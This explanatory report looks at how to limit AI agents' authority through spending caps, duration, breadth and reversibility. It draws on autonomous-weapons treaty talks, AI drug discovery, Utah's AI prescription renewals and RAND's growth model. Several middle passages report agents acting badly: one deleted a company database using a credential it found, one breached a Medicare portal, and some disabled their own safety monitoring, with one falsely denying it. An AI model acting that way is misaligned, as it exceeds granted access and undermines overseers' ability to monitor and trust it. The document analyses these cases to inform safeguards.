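When an action affects another company, an agent may be able to compensate for it. *POLAR* describes systems that plan a compensating action for each step and carry these out in reverse order if the job fails. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first, then the flight. This works only if the hotel and the airline accept cancellations. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

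Actions usually become harder to undo over time because other people build on the results. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that another person had changed after an agent edited them. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also deleted the other person's work. Merging the versions kept that work if the agent and the other person had edited separate paragraphs, but could not resolve overlapping edits.

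These techniques suit files, databases and software better than dealings with other people. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, saving a copy of each eligible file would have removed only one of the 1,904 approvals. A backup cannot undo a message that an outsider has already read. An operator can hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can stop a bad one, but the delay helps only if someone is checking the queue.

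## Can one dimension be limited while the others are widened?

A cap on one dimension can lose much of its effect when somebody widens another. A company that limits an agent to $500 per payment still risks far more if it lets the agent run all night than if it lets it run for ten minutes. The Red Cross has proposed a separate limit on each aspect of an autonomous weapon's operation.

### The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons

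An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. It compares sensor readings with a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes a ban on weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and on weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would face separate limits on target type, duration, geographic area and scale of operation, and could be used only in situations where no civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it.

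These limits match three of the four dimensions of authority fairly well. Target type and area restrict breadth, duration restricts unsupervised time, and scale restricts how much ammunition the weapon may use. A fatal strike cannot be reversed, so the ICRC would instead keep the weapon away from civilians.

The ICRC states the limits separately, but its reason for them is their combined effect. The laws of war require a human to judge whether an attack is lawful. A commander who doesn't know which strike will happen has to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. A weapon that covers one square kilometre for one hour gives the commander one combination of place and time to assess, while one that covers 20 square kilometres for 12 hours gives 240.

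The safe duration also depends on the type of target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An attack on the bus might be lawful while it carries soldiers but a crime after they leave. A warship remains a military target all day, so a weapon that may attack only warships can safely operate for longer than one that may also attack buses.

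Landmines show what can happen when a single limit is missing. A mine can perform only one action, stays in one place and uses one explosive charge, but it may remain active for years. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines. Armed forces combine several limits on most other autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

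### How the limits fared in the 2026 talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by the expert group of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, called on states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out autonomously. By August 2026 the draft no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and the ICRC asked states to restore that restriction. The draft still contained the other limits on September 1, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The September draft also required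 that only a human could change the weapon's targets or the terms of its mission.

The group adopted a weaker text three days later. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards in about 15 hours of closed talks. They deleted requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. NV does not list the limits on time and area among the deletions. But those limits are less useful without predictability, because a commander can't assess what a weapon might strike in an hour if its behaviour is unknown.

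The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's chair saying that the adopted text still required human judgement and control and set out measures to ensure them. It also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

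In November the member states met to decide whether to begin those negotiations. A clear majority at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the final night. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

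The states instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, and will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

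Russia argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that humans should control them but wants each state to choose how. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey asks that the final report not affect states' freedom to do research or oblige them to share source code and training data. Most governments taking part replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* also disputes the argument that the weapons could reduce harm, because it finds no better outcomes for civilians in today's most technologically advanced conflicts.

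These objections are about who should set the limits and whether they should be binding, not whether a weapon's duration can be limited separately from its area. But who sets the limits affects how well they work together. If each state decides for itself, a commander under pressure could extend a weapon's operating time from one hour to twelve without narrowing its area or its list of targets.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

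The same problem arises with money. Suppose an agent can take 60 actions an hour for 8 hours, and may spend up to $500 on each. That makes 480 actions. If one action in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake costs the full $500, and the company recovers half of what it loses, the expected loss is

480 × 1/1,000 × $500 × 1/2 = $120

But the most that the agent could spend is

480 × $500 = $240,000

The $500 limit applies to every action and still allows the agent to spend 2,000 times the expected loss.

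The expected loss is a good guide if mistakes are independent. There is then a 38 percent chance of at least one mistake in a shift, but only about a 1 percent chance of more than two. Mistakes can also share a cause, as when a misleading web page leads a purchasing agent to place forty bad orders. If the agent misunderstands its instructions in one shift out of 1,000 and gets every action in that shift wrong, the average is still one mistake per 1,000 actions and the expected loss is still $120. But the entire loss, $120,000, now occurs in that one shift.

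A faster model makes the worst case larger without any change in permissions. At 600 actions an hour, the same agent could spend $2.4 million in a shift.

A limit on total spending solves this problem, often without restricting ordinary work. If a typical action costs $10, an ordinary shift costs $4,800. A cap of $6,000 per job would allow that work and reduce the agent's maximum spending of $240,000 by a factor of 40. The $500 limit would still help by preventing one mistaken payment from using up the whole $6,000.

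Now suppose the company lets the agent work for 24 hours on one job. At $600 an hour, the agent reaches the cap after ten hours and stops. Somebody then has to decide whether to give the longer job a larger budget. If the company limited only each action, it could triple its possible loss without anyone making that decision.

### When access supplies the resources

An agent with no budget can still use a lot of other people's time and money. Suppose an office agent can't make payments but can email all 2,000 employees. If it asks each one to fill in a five-minute form, it uses about 167 hours of staff time. If it can also manage the company's cloud computing account, it could rent 100 machines at $30 an hour each, which would come to $180,000 over a 60-hour weekend.

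A budget of zero limits resource control only if it covers everything the agent's tools can consume. The company could cap the number of people the agent may email each day and ask the cloud provider to limit the agent to five machines.

Permission to spend money can also increase an agent's breadth. An agent that can't use a telephone but has $50 to spend can pay a freelancer to make the call. If the company blocked phone calls because it doesn't want the agent contacting customers, it would have to restrict what the agent can buy as well as how much it can spend.

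### Reversible steps with a permanent result

A cap on irreversible actions has a similar weakness, because many small steps can add up to a change that nobody can undo. Suppose a purchasing agent can place only orders that the company can cancel within a week. Every week the agent moves another 2 percent of the company's orders from a local supplier to a cheaper one abroad. After 40 weeks it has moved 80 percent of them, and the local supplier, which depended on this customer, closes. The company can't undo the closure, even though it could have reversed any one of the weekly changes that led to it.

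Someone checking each order would find nothing wrong. But if a rule required a person to review the arrangement once 20 percent of the orders had moved, the reviewer would catch the change in week ten, when the local supplier still had most of the business.

Dependence on the agents themselves can build up in the same way. Donnat warns that once a way of using agents becomes part of a company's software, business model and users' expectations, it quickly becomes more expensive to replace. A manager who hands over one task a week might be able to take each one back the next day, but after two years the people who knew how to do the work may have left.

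### What an agent may do and what it can reach

An agent's effective reach can exceed its written limits, because it includes everything the agent can do, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. For example, if an agent has permission to read a folder and one of the documents contains the password to the payroll system, the agent has a larger reach than its operator thinks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a credential in a file it could read.

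Donnat divides an agent's possible actions into four sets. Theoretical actions are those that the AI system is capable of in principle. Practicable actions are those that the tools and outside services around it make possible. Authorised actions are those that the rules permit, and actual actions are those the agent tends to take. Donnat relates the sets as follows, where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the overlap of":

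actual ⊆ practicable ∩ authorised ⊆ theoretical

Under this formula, an agent never does anything unauthorised. But Donnat also writes that agents can break the rules, so somebody has to design a way to enforce them. If an agent might break a rule, only the practicable set limits the damage, so an operator who wants to know the worst case should examine what the agent is able to do rather than what its instructions allow.

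OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show that this difference matters in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A list of the agent's permitted tools would have understated its reach, because the agent gained access that nobody had granted it.

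In two later cases, the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can change its own monitoring can extend how long it works unsupervised, so limiting duration also requires limiting breadth by keeping the monitoring settings out of the agent's reach.

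Nineteen cases don't show how often this happens, because the count leaves out the jobs that went well. It also includes only cases OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

### One score or several

The four dimensions strongly affect each other, but Donnat argues against replacing separate levels with a single score for authority. Donnat's scheme splits an agent's autonomy into eight functions, including perception, planning, execution and the coordination of other agents. An agent that plans freely but can do little on its own could get the same total as one that follows a human's plan but executes it freely, although the two create different risks. A limit on the total would also restrict functions that could safely have more freedom.

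The spending example shows how much information a total can leave out. The table compares three agents that each do one job, with the same chance of error per action and the same recovery rate as before.

| Actions in the job | Limit per action | Most it could spend | Expected loss | Human time to check every action at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $120 | 10 minutes |
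| 480 | $500 | $240,000 | $120 | 80 hours |
| 4,800 | $50 | $240,000 | $120 | 800 hours |

The three agents would get the same score based on either dollar figure. But the first needs only one approval, and anyone risking $240,000 would be willing to take ten minutes over it. Approving each of the third agent's actions is almost impossible, so its operator has to rely on a total cap or on samples of its work.

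*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts one agent as having less authority than another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension and stricter on at least one. By this definition, taking away an agent's payment card but letting it run overnight neither increases nor reduces its authority. The paper calls this a lateral change. Such a change deserves a fresh review, because an operator can't assume that the stricter limit makes up for the looser one.

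Donnat also gives the strongest warning against setting the dimensions one at a time. In one example, a firm's trading agent watches the markets and devises its own strategies, but may trade only shares, within fixed limits. Under competitive pressure, the managers remove the limits and let the agent trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The risk remains contained because the law still requires a person to sign those contracts. Regulators then separately allow automated systems to make binding commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept trades directly from agents. Now the agent can commit the firm to large obligations faster than people can follow, and its losses could spread to other firms that don't know they are dealing with an AI.

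The managers and the regulators each made a reasonable change while relying on a limit that the other controlled, so neither group would have seen the danger by looking only at its own decision. Donnat proposes making one permission depend on another, for example by requiring extra disclosure or a delay before settlement for any agent that has few limits on its trades and can deal in several kinds of asset.

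The two arguments are compatible, because Donnat describes an agent by its separate levels and then judges the risk of the combination. It is hard to know which combinations are dangerous, and Donnat acknowledges that nobody has worked this out systematically. The trading case is hypothetical, so it shows how a combination could go wrong but not how often one does.

### When a separate limit holds

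Some limits hold whatever happens on the other dimensions. A launcher loaded with four missiles can't fire a fifth, no matter how long it operates, how large an area it covers or how badly its software performs. The number of missiles limits the total number of shots, and the software can't change it.

A limit on duration can work the same way if a separate timer disables the weapon. The ICRC's proposal includes self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. A limit on target type is much weaker, because it depends on the weapon's ability to tell a tank from a tractor. A rule that no civilians may be present depends on the commander's information, and it becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is active.

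For software agents, the equivalent of the missile count is a spending cap enforced by a bank, which refuses payments beyond the first $6,000. The bank has to count everything the agent causes to be spent, including spending by other agents it starts. If an agent with a $6,000 cap can launch ten copies, each with the same cap, together they can spend $66,000, so the cap should apply to the account they all share.

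A limit also has to apply when an action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an approved trade waiting in a queue. Before the system submits the trade, new evidence triggers an operator rule that lowers the agent's trading limit. A system that checks the limit only at approval would still carry out the trade. In the paper's design, each approval includes the version number of the agent's authority at the time. The final checkpoint rejects a trade with an old number, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

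That design can also reduce an agent's authority when the agent hasn't changed. If markets become far more volatile than they were in the agent's tests, the rules can lower its trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. The paper tested the design in a simulated trading system, so the results are evidence that the mechanism can work in software, but not that it prevents harm in other fields. The paper also cautions that a requirement in the rules doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

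Money, computing time, messages and hours are easy to count, so an operator can set a firm limit on each and widen the other dimensions with some confidence. Slow changes, such as the loss of a supplier, are much harder to count because the operator first has to guess which total to track. For example, an agent could stay within every spending limit for 40 weeks while shifting orders away from a local supplier, and only someone who thought to track that supplier's share of orders would see the problem in time.

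## What authority would it take to cure diseases faster?

AI companies promise faster cures more often than any other benefit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The AI he describes would have a great deal of authority.

### A virtual biologist

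Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than just a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments, run them with laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run, and invent new methods. It could order materials, direct staff and work for weeks on one task, asking for clarification when necessary. It would therefore need the authority to take many kinds of action, work unsupervised for long periods, and control equipment and staff time. Amodei doesn't propose letting it decide alone which patients receive an untested drug.

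Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Amodei doubts that AI could make such discoveries a hundred times as often, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

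The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because bacteria have thousands of odd features and a very clever researcher in 1990 might have had to test many of them to find the useful one. If so, faster discovery depends on access to laboratories as well as intelligence.

A discovery also has to become a treatment. Amodei notes that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and thinks a highly effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccine trials produced results quickly partly because many volunteers caught the virus within months, and trials for a slow disease can't produce results that fast. Amodei later suggested in an interview that trials might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

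### One drug from target to patient

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In July 2026, it announced rentosertib's Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval.

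To choose a target, the company's PandaOmics software combined molecular data from scarred tissue with research papers and patents. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among one class of proteins. An AI needs to read widely to do this, but it doesn't need to act. Scientists can debate the shortlist for a month with little delay to a project that will last for years, and a bad choice would waste those years.

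A second program, Chemistry42, generated and improved the molecule. Insilico reports that it usually makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project and selects a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. If a chemist spent 15 minutes approving each of 200 molecules, that would take 50 hours over a project of a year or more, so an AI that could order the molecules itself would save very little time. It would save much more in a laboratory like Ginkgo's, where GPT-5 chose thousands of recipes per round.

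Animal studies come next, and they can take months because researchers have to wait for a disease to develop or a harmful effect to appear. An AI could choose the doses and analyse the results. Having a person approve the plan beforehand would add perhaps a few days.

After testing rentosertib's safety in people, researchers ran a small trial in patients. They randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while the placebo group lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but the groups averaged only 18 patients,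 and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

The Phase III trial should give a much better answer. Insilico plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who receives which. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the drug would be the first of its kind if it beat standard care and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

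People had already shortened this path without giving an AI any authority. In June 2025, Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico would skip an intermediate trial in China and go straight to Phase III. It announced the start of that Phase III trial about a year later. Preparing a large trial involves regulators, hospitals and manufacturing, so an AI with more authority could have saved only part of that year.

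If the trial succeeds, a regulator has to review the results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review a standard application in about ten months and a priority one in about six. An AI could read the application and check the analysis in much less time, and officials could still make the decision.

The table summarises what each step requires. The decision times are rough estimates, except for the FDA's review.

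| Step | Authority that would help an AI | Time for people to decide | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Access to read many data sources | Weeks | Collecting tissue and data |
| Designing the molecule | Computing time in a sealed workspace | Hours | Very little |
| Making and testing it | Control of equipment and materials | Minutes per molecule | Chemistry and growing cells |
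| Animal studies | Control of equipment and staff time | Days | Months of observation |
| Human trials | Access to hospitals and patient records | Weeks or months per trial | Recruitment and observation |
| Approval | None, if it only advises officials | Six to ten months in the US | Answering the regulator's questions |
| Prescribing | Permission to authorise a drug | Minutes, plus the wait for a doctor | Pharmacy supply |

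### How much of a trial's length is human delay?

The length of a trial is roughly

time for decisions + time to recruit patients + time to observe the last patient.

In rentosertib's Phase III trial, the last term is 12 months. If hospitals enrol 16 patients a month, recruitment takes 20 months. If human decisions in planning, ethical review and analysis add another 12 months, the whole trial takes 44 months. An AI that made every decision instantly would reduce this to 32 months, and no further authority over decisions could reduce it more.

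Recruiting patients depends partly on labour, so AI might speed that up too. The earlier trial averaged only about three patients per site. An AI that could search medical records and write to hospitals might find patients faster, but it would need access to a lot of private data, and each patient would still have to agree to take part.

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups supports him. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

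n = 21 × (σ/d)²

patients, where d is the drug's average effect and σ measures how much patients vary. With 160 patients in each group, a trial can reliably detect an effect of 0.36σ. If the drug worked twice as well, 40 patients per group would be enough, and recruiting 80 patients in total would take 5 months instead of 20. The trial would then take 29 months, even with a full year of human decisions.

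In this example, a better drug saves 15 months, while removing all human delay saves 12. An AI capable enough to design the better drug could do so without any authority over the trial. Capability would also reduce failures. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, a company needs ten attempts on average for each success. If better predictions doubled the success rate, it would need five.

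Smaller trials are more likely to miss side effects, though. If a side effect harms one patient in a hundred, a trial that gives the drug to 160 people has an 80 percent chance of including at least one person it harms, compared with 33 percent for a trial that gives it to 40. Regulators may therefore insist on a larger trial for safety even when a small one would prove that the drug works.

### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

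Laboratory research may benefit more from authority than trials do, since much of it can't be done at a desk. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judged that 6 of them, such as writing grant applications and teaching, need only abstract reasoning. The other 8 include preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes, and four of the five most important tasks are among them.

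The method is very rough, and Epoch calls its labels guesses. It labeled each task as needing only reasoning or needing more, although most tasks mix thinking with practical work. For example, it put "plan and direct studies" among the tasks that need more, but much of the planning is reasoning. Moving that task would raise the number that need only reasoning from 6 to 7, which is half of the list. Some tasks also overlap, and the survey's importance scores don't measure how long each task takes.

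Even a rough share is useful, because it helps to show how far AI could accelerate research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents a model in which progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything back. Suppose AI starts out no cheaper than people and then becomes unlimitedly productive at its share of the tasks. Jones's equations imply that progress from a fixed budget can rise at most by a factor of

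(1 − γ)^(−(1 − 1/θ))

where γ is the AI's share of the tasks. The number θ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the slowest tasks limit the rest.

If AI does 6 of the 14 tasks (γ = 6/14) and θ is −1, the limit is about a 3.1-fold increase. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, it is 1.75-fold. For Amodei's tenfold increase, AI would have to do at least 10 of the 14 tasks if θ is −1, and at least 13 with the strongest bottlenecks. These figures are only rough because the calculation treats all the tasks as equally important.

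It does support part of Amodei's argument. A system that can only reason and write leaves most of the list to people, however intelligent it is. Access to laboratory robots could let it do more of the list, if the robots can do the work. An AI could also tell technicians what to do, but then their working hours would limit progress.

### AI prescribing in Utah

An approved drug helps only the patients who receive it, and prescribing it takes a doctor's time. In most of the United States, an AI can't lawfully prescribe because state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Changing those laws to let AI prescribe would also give it the authority to do so, which could remove both the legal delay and the wait for a doctor.

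Utah has started to test such a grant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Both parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and either may end it at any time. The AI may renew only listed drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it can't start or change a treatment. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, counts 192 listed drugs, for conditions such as diabetes and depression.

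Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects and other medicines. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. The fee is $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

This authority is narrow, in some ways like that of an insulin pump with fixed limits. The AI has one main action, and the patient or insurer pays for a known quantity of pills. A patient can stop taking a drug but may not recover from the harm it has done. A 30-day limit gives up to twelve chances a year to notice a problem, compared with about four for a 90-day limit.

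The service began in January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported seven months later that doctors were still reviewing every case. The results so far therefore measure the quality of the AI's recommendations but don't show what happens when it acts alone. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred 28 percent to a doctor. The published percentages imply the following for every 1,000 requests.

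| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI, leaving about 22 renewals that neither doctor supported. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

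If each review takes five minutes, doctors need 83 hours to review 1,000 requests. They would need 23 hours if they reviewed only the cases that the AI refers to them. Doctronic plans to move in that direction, first by having doctors check a 10 percent sample. Since this would save most of the review time, unsupervised work is required if the goal is to free doctors from routine renewals. It is helpful but not required if the goal is to spare patients an appointment, because a doctor can review a request without seeing the patient.

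The case against autonomy is that the AI may not know a patient's condition has changed. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. The Utah programme's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Smith and ten other board members asked the state to halt the programme, which it had launched without consulting them. Utah has since removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

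About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers found weaknesses in the system that someone could deliberately exploit. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicine. He attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the medicine. That 30 percent includes people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal doesn't help them.

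Such a grant of authority can also expand. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes Mello's concern about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the system is safe. A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric drugs under its own agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or the patient asks for a person. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four pilots and reported that two of the state's large health systems had signed on.

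### A whole biologist or specialised systems?

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants medical AI that is extremely capable within a limited field. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI* (2025), he proposes "humanist superintelligence", which people would design for particular domains and keep under control. His medical example is cheap, accurate diagnosis at the level of an expert. He wants to avoid a fully autonomous system that can improve itself without limit.

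Suleyman emphasises better diagnosis, which an AI can provide as advice and which helps people get existing treatments. Amodei emphasises new treatments, which his virtual biologist would invent. Suleyman expects specialised AI to help with science too, but he doesn't explain in his short essay how such systems would work as fast as one that can direct a whole research programme.

Limiting an AI to one field doesn't limit its authority, since a specialised medical system could still order surgery or change a whole hospital's prescriptions. Suleyman's proposal would need separate limits on what a medical system may do, like those in Utah's agreement.

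Rentosertib is evidence that specialised systems can contribute a lot. Insilico used separate programs to find the target, design the molecule and predict trial results, while people ran the company and the trials. However, the drug hasn't yet passed its Phase III trial, and it is a single treatment, whereas Amodei's larger claim is about new methods that could lead to many treatments at once.

How much autonomy an AI biologist needs depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose a project needs 50 experiments in sequence, and a scientist takes a day to approve each one. If an experiment takes a month, approvals add 50 days to about four years of work. If a robot can finish an experiment in an hour, the project takes 52 days with approvals and about two days without them. The scientist could approve a whole series in advance, but only if she can set limits that cover experiments nobody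 has designed yet.

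## How much economic growth depends on AI working without people?

AI can raise economic output by helping people work better or by doing the work itself. Only the second use requires AI to act without people, since an assistant can leave every decision to the person it helps. The difference in growth between the two uses roughly measures how much growth an economy loses by keeping people involved in all its work.

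RAND, an American research organisation, estimated this difference in October 2025. Its report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can add more agents by buying computers.

### The formulas for Tool World and Agent World

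In both worlds, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour. If H is the number of human workers, output in Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

and in Agent World it is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

where N is the number of agents and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, between 1 and 10. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and firms add 100 agents, each as productive as a person. The amount of labour doubles, and output rises by 57 percent with the same capital and technology. In Tool World, the same computers would add no labour at all.

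The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ × C

Nobody knows χ, the number of full-time agents that one unit of computing can support, so Sytsma varies it a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01. Sytsma assumes that society invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output in computing each year, and that hardware gets 15 percent cheaper a year. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, χ is also assumed to rise as hardware gets cheaper, to represent agents helping to create more agents.

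Technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, although each advance gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes every human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, each equivalent to 1 to 20 human researchers.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities.

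| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 times |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and the median difference was 2.6 points. Descriptions of the resulting gap in output vary. The report's results table gives 3.55 times, its summary gives both "three times" and 3.6 times, and RAND's web page also has "nearly four times".

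Even 3.55 is much higher than the ratio in a typical run. After 20 years, an economy that grows 4.6 percent a year is only 1.65 times as large as one that grows 2.0 percent. The average is higher because a few runs produce enormous economies. If one run in 1,000 ended with an economy a thousand times larger, that alone would add 1 to the average ratio.

Sytsma also finds a threshold in the share of researchers who are agents. At 90 percent or more, Agent World grows far faster than Tool World by 2045, but below 25 percent the gain is small. Sytsma's report puts the advantage at the higher share at more than 15 points in its introduction, 25 or more in its summary, and more than 30 in its results section. No table gives the figure, but the results section describes the simulations most directly. All three figures are for growth around 2045, not the 20-year average.

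The share of agents in research is an outcome of each simulation, so this threshold doesn't show that a government could gain 30 points of growth by replacing more of its researchers. Runs reach 90 percent because agents are cheap and plentiful, which also increases the labour available for everything else. In these runs, technology in 2045 improves at about 1.4 times its initial rate, which Sytsma set at 0.9 percent a year. Most of the 30 points therefore seem to come from additional labour and capital rather than faster invention.

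The number of agents per unit of computing explains more of the variation between runs than anything else. Investment in computing and the agents' productivity in research also matter a lot. The gain depends on two dimensions of authority, breadth, because agents can take any job, and unsupervised duration, because they use none of people's time. It also takes a great deal of computing power, but firms could make every purchase themselves, so the results don't show that AI has to control money. The formulas don't include irreversibility, although agents that replaced every surgeon and builder would have to take many permanent actions.

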